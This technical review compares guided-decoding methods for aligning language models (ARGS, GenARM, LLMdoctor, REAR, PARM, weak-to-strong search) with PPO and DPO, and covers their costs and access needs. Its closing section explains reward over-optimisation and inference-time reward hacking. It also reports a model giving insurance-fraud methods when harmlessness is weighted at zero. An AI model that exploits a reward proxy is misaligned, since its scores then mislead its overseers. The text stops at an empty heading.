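Classical RLHF uses PPO, so a comparison with DPO answers only part of the question. On the Reddit summaries, PARGS and PPO had nearly the same average reward, with a difference of 0.05 that was well within the standard errors of about 0.2. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to PPO 56% of the time, which is also compatible with a tie if it judged 100 pairs, the number used for the reward averages. The base model was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters.

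Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with PPO less directly, in an experiment on balancing helpfulness against harmlessness in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA. The comparison used a series of PPO models, each trained on a different weighting of two reward models. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 500 prompts, and GenARM performed about as well as the PPO models across the range of weightings.

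That result is encouraging, but the two methods used different reward models. PPO used two from earlier research that score whole answers, while GenARM trained its own on about 10,000 examples. Better rewards on either side could have hidden a difference between the methods.

Including the OPT experiment, guided decoding matched or beat PPO in all three comparisons. None of them used a base model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the PPO run whose settings are clearest used a toolkit's defaults. PPO is known to be sensitive to its settings, so a research group promoting an alternative can easily end up with a weak version of it. The results support the claim that guided decoding can compete with an ordinary PPO run on a small model, but they are much weaker evidence that it can compete with the carefully tuned RLHF that large developers use.

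### LLMdoctor

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, make a stronger claim, that guided decoding can clearly beat DPO. Their method combines two models' probabilities by the same rule as GenARM but trains the guiding model differently. GenARM learns from the total score of each answer and has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. LLMdoctor first estimates a reward for each token, in three steps:

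1. The base model reads every answer in the preference data twice, once under an instruction to be helpful and thorough and once under an instruction to be lazy and unhelpful.
2. The method compares the probabilities that each token receives under the two instructions. A large difference suggests that the token matters to the quality of the answer, while small differences count as zero.
3. Important tokens receive a positive reward if they come from the preferred answer and a negative one if they come from the rejected answer.

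The guiding model then trains on these rewards. It also learns a value for every unfinished text, and the loss trains its token probabilities to agree with the change in value and the accumulated reward between any two points in an answer. Each answer therefore gives many training constraints, whereas the GenARM loss has only one comparison per pair of answers.

The LLMdoctor test follows the GenARM design, with LLaMA-7B and 300 HH-RLHF prompts, but uses GPT-4o as the judge. LLMdoctor won 57.80% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 35.80%. Counting ties as half a win, it scored 61%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 66%, so its lead over DPO is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Against GenARM, it won 58.50% and lost 34.30%.

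Other features of the experiment make the lead less certain. Shen and colleagues tried several guidance strengths on the HH-RLHF test set and chose λ = 0.8 because it scored best against DPO. They chose the threshold for small differences in the same way. Choosing settings on the test data tends to inflate the final score. They also describe the DPO baseline inconsistently. They first give its settings as one epoch and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but elsewhere they list three epochs and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for all baselines.

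Shen and colleagues also report results for the older methods. Against DPO, GenARM scores 52.25%, CARDS 41.55%, Transfer Q* 33.37% and ARGS 26.24%, all within a point of the GenARM paper's figures. Two independent samples of 300 prompts would typically differ by about three points, even with the same judge and settings. Here the judge was different, and the listed limit on answer length was 512 tokens instead of 128. The two sets of results probably share prompts or replies, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations that GenARM is level with DPO.

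Shen and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. Without the flow-guided rewards, the score against DPO fell from 61% to 52.76%, and without the loss that links different points in an answer, it fell to 53.15%. Both scores are close to GenARM's and statistically indistinguishable from a tie. If the full result holds up, the improvement comes from better token rewards and the training built on them, since the rule for combining the two models hasn't changed.

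### Do the results carry over to newer models?

*LLMdoctor* appeared in 2026, but its experiments use LLaMA-7B and Tulu 2, both from 2023. The other comparisons with PPO and DPO in this section also use base models from 2023 or earlier. These models had little or no preference training, so either method had plenty of room to improve them. The later tests of ARGS on Llama 3 Instruct models measured only what guidance adds to an already trained model, and they found little improvement.

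Most of the replies were also short. The main GenARM test limited them to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, which leaves little room for errors to build up from token to token. On the longer AlpacaEval answers, Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish, and they had to cut λ from 1.5 to 0.4 to prevent it. GenARM did better on these answers, but each was still a single reply to a single request.

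An agent has to choose a series of actions, and one bad choice can spoil everything that follows. The closest evidence on agent tasks is the comparison with GRPO-trained models in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, but that method selects among parallel attempts at a task, whereas ARGS and GenARM adjust the choice of every token.

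## What can be changed without retraining?

RLHF builds the reward, the guidance strength and the base model into one set of weights, so changing any of them usually takes another training run. Guided decoding keeps them separate until the model writes an answer, so an operator can change the strength from one request to the next, swap the reward model, weight several rewards against each other, or use the same reward model with a different base model. Trained models can approximate some of these changes without a full RLHF run, so guided decoding has a larger advantage for some changes than for others.

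### Changing the guidance strength

In RLHF, developers choose λ before training and have to train again to see the effect of a different value. In guided decoding, λ is a number in the sampling rule, so a service could set it high for a question about medication and low for a short story. The useful range is limited, though, and longer answers may need a lower value.

A trained model isn't stuck at one strength if the operator has also kept the base model. The operator can then score each candidate token by

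log π₀(v | h) + s · [ log π_trained(v | h) − log π₀(v | h) ]

Applying this rule to whole answers would give the tilted distribution at s times the training strength, but applying it token by token gives an approximation. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a version called emulated fine-tuning, in which the difference in brackets comes from two small models and π₀ is a large one. Like guided decoding, the rule needs more than one model for every token, so the freedom to change λ is an advantage only over a trained model running alone.

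### Swapping the reward

With classical RLHF, a new preference requires a new reward model and then a new reinforcement-learning run. ARGS needs only the reward model, which may already exist. GenARM needs a new autoregressive reward model, but no reinforcement learning.

GenARM saves less effort when the alternative is DPO. Xu and colleagues used LoRA for both methods in their main test, and an operator could swap either set of add-on matrices between requests. If the base model is small enough to train, adding one preference takes about the same effort with either method.

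Neither approach is practical for a preference that only one user holds. The obvious solution is to put the preference in the prompt, which works with any model that follows instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, start from this and use the base model as its own reward model. They compare the probability of an answer with and without the preference in the prompt. With q for the question and p for the preference, an answer's score is

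log π₀(y | q) + λ · [ log π₀(y | q, p) − log π₀(y | q) ]

The term in brackets is the reward for respecting the preference. At λ = 1, the score is the answer's log-probability under the full prompt. At the default, λ = 20, the preference counts 20 times as much as it does in ordinary use.

Suppose a user asks for enjoyable ways to study maths and mentions disliking games. One answer suggests points and badges, and its log-probability is −50 without the preference and −52 with it. Another suggests a study group, and its log-probability is −60 without the preference and −58 with it. Each answer's score is its log-probability without the preference plus λ times the change the preference makes. At λ = 1 the first answer scores higher, −52 to −58, because it is the more natural reply to the question. The second scores higher once λ exceeds 2.5, and at λ = 20 it leads by −20 to −90.

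REAR uses this score to choose between texts the base model has already written, without changing the token probabilities. It either picks the best of 16 complete answers or runs a tree search that compares unfinished answers at each line break. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three PrefEval tests measure whether a model follows preferences from earlier in a conversation, and Multifaceted Bench grades answers against criteria written for each prompt.

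| Test | Greedy decoding | Best-of-16 with REAR | Tree search with REAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implicit choice | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implicit preference | 12.0 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

In best-of-N selection, REAR also beat a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. Varying λ between 3 and 50 had little effect. On the explicit-preference test, best-of-16 scored between 71.4 and 74.1 over that range, peaking at λ = 20. Some of the main results seem to use the best λ for the task, since the 16.2 reported for implicit preferences matches the score at λ = 50, while the score at λ = 20 was 15.4.

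REAR can only amplify a preference that already affects the base model's output. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 unrelated turns between the stated preference and the question, greedy decoding scored 4.0 on the explicit-preference test and the tree search scored 7.2. The relative gain is large, but the model still failed to follow the user's preference most of the time.

### Weighting several rewards

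People often want qualities that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The standard RLHF approach is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a weighted sum of rewards. Each set of weights needs its own training run, so trying every weighting in 10% steps takes 11 runs for two rewards and 66 for three.

GenARM trains one reward model per preference and combines them when it generates the answer. With π₁, π₂ and so on for the reward models and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for their strengths, the rule is

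probability of v ∝ π₀(v | h) · π₁(v | h)^λ₁ · π₂(v | h)^λ₂ · …

For example, suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The helpfulness model gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6.

| Helpfulness strength | Harmlessness strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
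| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

When the two reward models have equal strength, B becomes the most likely token even though neither model ranks it first, because A and C each get a low probability from one of them.

In the Alpaca-7B experiment, where this rule did about as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning with PPO, Xu and colleagues also compared it with rewarded soups. That method trains one model per preference, here with DPO, and averages the models' weights in the desired proportions. The result takes little compute to run because it is a single model, but averaging the weights doesn't necessarily average the behaviour. At a given level of harmlessness, GenARM's answers were generally more helpful than rewarded soups'.

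One prompt was a request for instructions on posting a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A DPO model trained only for helpfulness suggested using the president's profile photo, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness warned about impersonation and suggested a parody account.

Equal coefficients don't mean the two qualities matter equally, because the reward models had different training scales. In the experiment, the helpfulness coefficient ran from 0 to 1 while the harmlessness coefficient ran from 5 down to 0. An operator would have to find a suitable balance by trying settings and reading the answers.

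### One reward model for every weighting

GenARM has two drawbacks when there are several preferences. It has to run a separate reward model for each preference at every token, and each model learns its preference without any information about the others. PARM, from Lin and colleagues, replaces these models with a single autoregressive reward model that takes the preference weights as an input.

PARM adapts LoRA, in which the addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM inserts a small square matrix W between them, so that the addition becomes B·W·A. Part of W is the same for all users, and a small trained layer computes the rest from the preference weights. Training repeats the following steps:

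1. Draw a random set of preference weights, such as 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness.
2. Compute the corresponding W.
3. Calculate GenARM's loss separately on the helpfulness labels and the harmlessness labels.
4. Add the losses in the proportions drawn, and update the parameters to reduce the total.

The operator sets the preference weights when a request arrives, and PARM guides the base model by GenARM's rule for a single reward. UniARM, from 2026, changes how the preference weights enter the model. It computes one set of internal features for all preferences, then scales and shifts each feature by amounts that depend on the weights. It also trains on an overall label for each pair, derived from the weighted scores of several reward models.

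Both papers tested the methods on Alpaca-7B with 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, scored the answers with two separate reward models, and reported two measures. Hypervolume is the area under the curve of best achievable trade-offs, so it is larger when the scores are high and cover a wide range. The mean inner product is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the user's weight for it, averaged over all weightings. It is high when the answers score well on what each user cares about.

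| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Inner product, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, *UniARM* | Inner product, *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |

The hypervolumes are fairly similar in the two papers, and PARM beats GenARM in both. The inner products vary more: GenARM's more than doubles from one paper to the other, which cuts PARM's lead from 224% to 54%. The answer limit also differed, at 1,024 tokens in the first paper and 512 in the second. Percentages are also a poor guide here, because adding one point to every reward would raise all the inner products by one and shrink the relative gaps.

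UniARM's lead needs an independent check. Reward models scored both its training pairs and its test answers, and if these were the same models, UniARM was trained directly on labels from the models that evaluated it. Its hypervolume was still 123.5 without the overall label, but the labels for the individual preferences may also have come from those models.

The time PARM saves depends on the size of the reward models. With three preferences and 1.1-billion-parameter reward models guiding a 7-billion-parameter base model, it cut generation time by about a fifth compared with GenARM. In the UniARM experiments, where 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 13-billion-parameter model, PARM and UniARM both took less than half as long as GenARM. Both are less flexible than GenARM, which can add a fourth preference by training one more reward model, while PARM would have to retrain its only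 one.

### What a weighted sum can't express

All of these methods describe a user by a list of weights, which can't express some reasonable preferences. Suppose answer A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, answer B scores 4 on both, and answer C scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. A user who wants at least 3 on each would choose B. B's weighted average is 4 whatever the weights, while at least one of A and C always averages 5 or more, so no weighting can make B more likely relative to both A and C.

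Lin and colleagues say PARM approximates the entire set of best trade-offs. Minimising a weighted sum finds trade-offs that can't be improved on every measure at once, but it can miss those that, like B, lie where the curve bends inward. Multi-objective RLHF has the same problem whenever it adds up rewards. A reward model trained on people's overall judgements could learn a minimum standard, but it would need its own preference data.

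Users may also choose weights that the operator shouldn't accept. Lin and colleagues asked PARM how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. It listed several methods when harmlessness had no weight and refused when harmlessness had full weight. With equal weights, it gave steps for avoiding detection, starting with making sure that all claims are accurate. A service that lets users adjust these weights would have to set a minimum for harmlessness.

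### Guiding a larger base model

GenARM's reward model can steer more than one base model, so a developer who can't afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model could train a 7-billion-parameter reward model and use it to steer the larger one. This is called weak-to-strong guidance.

Xu and colleagues extended their Tulu2 experiment to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. They used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide the supervised fine-tuned version at each size, whereas DPO required training each size separately. They again tested on AlpacaEval 2, which reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one that tries to remove the judge's bias towards long answers.

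In comparisons against the unguided Tulu2-7B, GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters, slightly worse at 13 billion, and worse still at 70 billion. At 70 billion, it still recovered more than 70% of the gap between the fine-tuned and DPO-trained models on both win rates. For example, if the fine-tuned model won 60% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 80%, recovering 70% of the gap would mean winning 74%.

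With GPT-4 as the reference, GenARM matched DPO at the two smaller sizes. At 70 billion parameters, it recovered over 60% of the gap in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. The estimate therefore depends considerably on the reference model. Xu and colleagues also used compressed versions of both 70-billion-parameter models to save computation.

Best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 than even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its short answers. GenARM did better than best-of-16 on the raw win rate, against the shorter answers of Tulu2-7B, and in direct comparisons at every model size.

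Their explanation also casts doubt on the other length-controlled results in the GPT-4 comparison, including GenARM's 60%. If the length control overcompensates for short answers, it may also distort the gap between the fine-tuned and DPO-trained models. The direct comparisons are better evidence that GenARM beats best-of-16, although they too rely on an automatic judge.

The same approach works with several preferences. In the *PARM* experiments, 7-billion-parameter reward models guided Alpaca-65B, and PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.7, compared with 114.8 for GenARM. Neither paper on these single-model methods trained a 65-billion-parameter model for comparison, so their results show which small reward model works best, but not how much quality the large model loses by not being trained.

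### Searching instead of changing token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues also steer large models with small ones, but they let the large model write whole chunks of text and use the small models only to choose among them. The score of a text is

log π_tuned(text) − log π_untuned(text)

where both models are small and differ only in preference training. This is the log-ratio that TreeBoN uses to compare fragments, except that here it comes from smaller models than the one writing the answer. The search itself is a chunk-level beam search, with chunks of 30 tokens in most of the AlpacaEval tests.

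Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one from Zephyr and one from Tulu2. On their own, the tuned models had length-controlled win rates of 13.2% and 9.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the models that the pairs were used to guide were considerably stronger.

| Base model | Unguided | Zephyr guidance | Tulu2 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
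| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

A weak model can help a stronger one in chunk-by-chunk search because it only has to recognise the better of several chunks, which is easier than writing them. But using the same score to choose among four complete answers (best-of-4) often gave much of the gain. With Zephyr guidance, best-of-4 brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 36.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to 19.6%. The search made more difference with the Tulu2 pair, where best-of-4 reached only 36.0% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

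Emulated fine-tuning, which adds the same log-ratio to the large model's scores at every token, made little difference. Llama-2-70B-Chat went from 16.2% to 15.5% with the Zephyr pair and 16.6% with the Tulu2 pair. Of these methods, this is the closest to GenARM, so GenARM may also do little for models that, like Llama-2-70B-Chat, have already been through RLHF. The Tulu2 models that GenARM improved had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. No experiment has compared GenARM with weak-to-strong search on the same base model.

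### When the small model knows less

A small reward model may score a stronger model's answers inaccurately. It may give a familiar mistake a higher score than a correct argument too complex for it to evaluate, and its training data may contain few answers as good as the stronger model's. This could be one reason GenARM performed worse than DPO at 70 billion parameters, although DPO may simply make better use of the same preference data in a larger model.

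GenARM has another weakness because its reward is a plain log-probability. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model gives the correct date of an event a probability of 90% and a wrong date 10%, while a small reward model gives them 30% and 70%. At λ = 1, GenARM's rule lowers the probability of the correct date to 79%, even though nobody expressed a preference for the wrong one. The log-ratio avoids this if preference training left the small model's probabilities for the dates unchanged, because the probabilities before and after training then cancel.

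AlpacaEval probably would not reliably detect such errors, because it measures which answer a judge prefers. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search can improve performance on tasks with checkable answers. When a base model knows much more than its guide, it would be useful to compare its factual accuracy before and after guidance.

### Steering lasts only while it runs

Guided decoding does not change the base model's weights. An operator who finds a fault in the reward model can replace it immediately and get the original behaviour back, whereas an RLHF developer would have to return to older weights or retrain.

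The same property makes guided decoding unsuitable for protecting a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads the base model can run it without the reward model, or with one trained for the opposite preference. Further training can also remove RLHF's effects, but it takes some data and effort that removing guidance doesn't. On a hosted service, users can't switch the guidance off, so the protection depends on the operator applying it to every request.

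## What does guided decoding cost, and what access does it need?

An operator runs RLHF or DPO once, and the trained model then needs no more computation per answer than the original model. Guided decoding avoids training the base model but adds computation to every answer, so which method uses less overall depends on how much text the operator expects to generate. Guided decoding also needs more access to the base model than some operators have.

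### Work per token

The base model runs once for every token it generates. GenARM adds one run of its reward model per token, and ARGS adds k runs, one for each candidate token. Best-of-N generates N full answers, and its reward model scores each one once. The table shows how many tokens each model processes for a 128-token answer, excluding the prompt.

| Method | Base model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
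| Unguided, or trained with PPO or DPO | 128 | 0 |
| GenARM | 128 | 128 |
| ARGS, k = 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Best-of-16 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The ARGS figure assumes caching, meaning that the reward model stores its intermediate results for text it has already read. Deng and Raffel explain that caching works when a model reads in one direction only, because a new token then doesn't change the results for earlier tokens. Without caching, the reward model would reread the whole answer so far for each candidate and process about 82,600 tokens instead of 1,280.

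Token counts are only a rough guide to how long decoding takes. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can read a finished answer in a single pass and score ten candidates in parallel. When a GPU handles one request at a time, it spends most of each pass loading the model's weights from memory, so scoring ten candidates together takes little longer than scoring one.

### Measured running times

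Xu and colleagues timed four methods on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 card, with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size.

| Method | Seconds per 128 tokens | Relative to GenARM |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 | 1.0 |
| ARGS | 7.74 | 1.1 |
| CARDS | 87.09 | 12.0 |
| Transfer Q* | 130.53 | 17.9 |

ARGS took only 6% longer than GenARM despite scoring ten candidates per step, so this implementation probably scored them in parallel. CARDS was slow because it generates segments and then discards many of them, and Transfer Q* was slow because it extends every candidate by 20 tokens. Xu and colleagues don't give a time for the unguided model, but GenARM should take roughly twice as long as that model because it runs two models of equal size in turn.

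Estimates of how much ARGS slows generation vary widely. Khanov and colleagues report that it took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with OPT-2.7B and k = 10. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that ARGS took 32 minutes to write 100 summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 2 minutes for the unguided model. On two other tasks, it took about 10 and 13 times as long as the unguided model.

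The size of the reward model probably explains much of the difference. Khanov and colleagues' OPT reward models had at most 350 million parameters, about an eighth of the base model's size, whereas Rashid and colleagues used reward models as large as the base model. Running a reward model of that size ten times in sequence would make generation about 11 times slower.

CARDS was faster than ARGS in the second set of tests, finishing the summaries in 17 minutes. Its speed depends on the minimum score a segment must reach before CARDS keeps it. When Rashid and colleagues raised this minimum from about 2 to 8.5, the time rose to 78 minutes.

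### Training the reward model

An autoregressive reward model takes little longer to train than an ordinary one, which scores whole answers. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 7-billion-parameter model, with the same data and LoRA settings. The autoregressive model took 12,162 seconds (about 3 hours 23 minutes), 4% longer than the ordinary model's 11,722 seconds.

Training a reward model also needs less memory than running DPO or PPO on a model of the same size. Rashid and colleagues note that DPO also has to load a frozen reference model, while PPO has to load both a reference model and a value function. They add that training a reward model takes fewer resources even when it is as large as the language model.

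Their own training times don't clearly support this. For the Reddit summaries, the ARGS reward model took 90 minutes on four A40 cards, or 360 card-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one card. However, they used LoRA for DPO and list no LoRA settings for the reward models, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

### When does DPO become cheaper?

A rough estimate is possible by counting arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. DPO then needs 8, because the reference model also has to read every training token. With B parameters in the base model, R in the reward model, T training tokens and G generated tokens, the costs are

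DPO: 8 · B · T

GenARM: 6 · R · T + 2 · R · G

The base model does the same work in both cases when it writes an answer, so that work drops out. The two costs are equal when

G / T = 4 · B/R − 3

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 70-billion-parameter base model, GenARM uses more total compute than DPO once the operator has generated 37 times as many tokens as the training data contained. If the base model also has 7 billion parameters, this happens once the operator has generated only as many tokens as the training data contained.

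For example, HH-RLHF has 112,000 training pairs. If each prompt and reply together averaged 200 tokens, one pass through the data would process about 45 million tokens. The larger base model would reach the break-even point after about 13 million answers of 128 tokens, and the smaller one after 350,000. A service with a million requests a day would reach that point in 13 days with the larger model and in less than nine hours with the smaller one.

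Under the same assumptions, the other methods have much lower break-even points. The figures below are multiples of the number of training tokens, and all assume a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Method | 70-billion-parameter base | 7-billion-parameter base |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 37 | 1 |
| ARGS, k = 10 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Guidance looks better when an operator needs many versions of a model. Ten preferences would take ten DPO runs, which would raise GenARM's factor for the larger model to 370 if each answer uses only one of the ten reward models. For a single preference, using LoRA for both methods lowers that factor from 37 to about 28, because training then skips most of the calculations for updating weights. The smaller model's factor stays at 1.

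Most of the factors that the estimate omits favour DPO. The reward model must also process every prompt, so with a 1,000-token prompt and a 128-token answer it processes nearly nine times as many tokens as the answer contains. The estimate also omits the memory that a second model occupies and the extra time users wait. Hardware is less efficient at generating text token by token than at training, so each operation takes more hardware time during generation.

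Guidance would stay cheaper than PPO for longer, because PPO also has to generate and score its own training answers.

### Cheaper variants

Rashid and colleagues also propose a faster method, FaRMA. Its reward model, like GenARM's, scores every possible next token in one run, but the scores don't have to be log-probabilities. Training alternates between the ordinary preference loss on complete answers and a second loss, which pushes the score of an unfinished text towards that of its best one-token extension. The score of an unfinished text should then equal the reward of the best complete answer that starts with it.

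This makes FaRMA optimistic. In the earlier example, token A was equally likely to lead to a reward of 0 or 2, and token B always led to 1. FaRMA would ideally score them 2 and 1. At λ = 1, these scores give A a probability of 73%, compared with 61% under the exact correction.

FaRMA was much faster than ARGS, however. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, it generated the 100 Reddit summaries in 5 minutes. Its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.46 for ARGS and 2.08 for DPO, which took 2 minutes. On dialogue, halving the size of the reward model cut the time from 5 minutes to 3, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41, not far above the unguided model's 1.18. Rashid and colleagues didn't test GenARM, so it's unclear whether FaRMA improves on it.

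Another approach borrows from speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up large models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, train the draft model with DPO and leave the large model unchanged. The large model accepts a proposed token v with probability

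min(1, π₀(v | h) / π_untuned(v | h))

where π_untuned is the draft model before DPO. The test ignores what DPO changed, so the preferences learned by the draft model survive it. When the large model rejects a token, the method draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The aim is the same as in emulated fine-tuning.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored the answers.

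| Method | Seconds per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.5 | 5.63 |
| Shifted speculative sampling | 10.7 | 6.14 |
| CARDS | 45.7 | 6.41 |
| Best-of-10 | 58.0 | 6.37 |

The new method achieved about 70% of best-of-10's improvement in less than a fifth of the time. These results come from a single run, and Li and colleagues gave the competing methods reward models no larger than the half-billion-parameter draft model, which may have weakened their results. Ordinary speculative sampling took 7.6 seconds, longer than the unguided model, although it is designed to be faster, so a better implementation could probably reduce the times.

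In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) also let a small model write the drafts, but use a reward model to choose among them. They report cutting total waiting time by up to 28% on reasoning benchmarks.

### Access to the base model

Token-level guidance has to change the next-token probabilities before the model picks a token, while best-of-N only needs finished answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also draws this distinction. A customer of a closed model that returns only text can therefore use best-of-N by sending the same prompt 16 times and scoring the answers on their own computer. They can't use token-level guidance, because the interface doesn't show the alternative tokens or let them replace a token before the model continues.

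Some methods need an intermediate level of access.

| What the operator can do | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Request complete answers | Best-of-N |
| Ask the model to continue a given text | Chunk-level search |
| Obtain the log-probabilities of a given text | REAR |
| Read the next-token probabilities and choose each token | ARGS and GenARM |

For REAR, Zhang and colleagues got the log-probabilities from SGLang, an open-source system for running language models. ARGS could in principle work with a closed service that returned the probabilities of the top ten tokens and accepted partly written answers. It would request one token at a time, so a 128-token answer would take 128 requests.

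Operators also need enough memory for the second model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up 14 gigabytes. This doubles the memory needed for a base model of the same size but adds only 10% for a 70-billion-parameter one. GenARM needs another 14 gigabytes for each additional preference, while PARM does not.

*FastGuide* (2026) ran into this limit with Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of an answer over several passes instead of writing them from left to right. An 8-billion-parameter reward model didn't fit on the same A5000 card as Dream-7B, so it needed a second card. *FastGuide* cut the time per answer from 88.1 seconds to 17.9 by reusing earlier guidance calculations and recomputing only part of the base model's work.

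### Matching vocabularies

GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. If "unhelpful" is a single token in one vocabulary but is split into "un" and "helpful" in the other, the probabilities don't match up and can't be multiplied. ARGS normally needs matching tokens too, but it could convert each candidate back to text and split it again with the reward model's tokenizer. This would make caching harder, and candidates that end mid-word might get unreliable scores.

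The GenARM experiments avoided the problem by taking both models from the same family. A developer who wants to combine different families has at least two options. One is to convert next-token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, a unit all models can share. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) did this, and used the difference between two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned and one untuned, to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The conversion adds some computation to every answer.

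*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) instead gives a model another model's vocabulary by calculating new internal representations for the tokens, without retraining. An open-source toolkit includes the method. A developer would have to convert each reward model only once, but would then need to check that it still scored answers well.

### Production use

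The research literature doesn't appear to document ARGS or GenARM running in a commercial product. This is weak evidence that nobody uses them, since companies seldom publish how their systems choose tokens. But a busy service also has practical reasons to prefer a trained model. It batches many users' requests to make full use of its hardware, and guidance would require it to run a second model in sync with the first for every token of every request.

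## Why does optimising a reward model too hard make answers worse?

PPO, best-of-N and guided decoding all favour answers that score highly on a reward model, which is sometimes wrong. At first the answers improve as their scores rise. Past a certain point, the true reward falls while the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

### Selecting for errors

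An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and overrated ones, so the chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

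Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. An answer with proxy reward s then has an expected true reward of

s · (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

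If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected true reward of 1. Errors of this kind make optimisation less effective than the scores indicate, but never harmful.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the base model's answers have true rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers perfectly and gives the remaining one a 10, whatever its quality. It would order about 99.9% of random pairs correctly. The table shows the results of using this reward model for best-of-N.

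| N | Chance of drawing a misjudged answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as the number of samples, N, increases, but best-of-1,000 gives worse answers than best-of-10. At N = 10,000, the procedure almost always returns an answer that the reward model has misjudged, and such answers are no better on average than a single random draw.

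### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model's scores are most likely to be badly wrong on answers unlike those in the preference data, where its accuracy is largely untested. Optimisation makes the highest-scoring answers common, including some the base model would almost never write.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation will then keep making answers longer after this stops improving them. They report seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where optimised models wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

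Both mechanisms are forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call selection for random errors "regressional Goodhart" and failure on unfamiliar answers "extremal Goodhart".

### A large reward model in place of people

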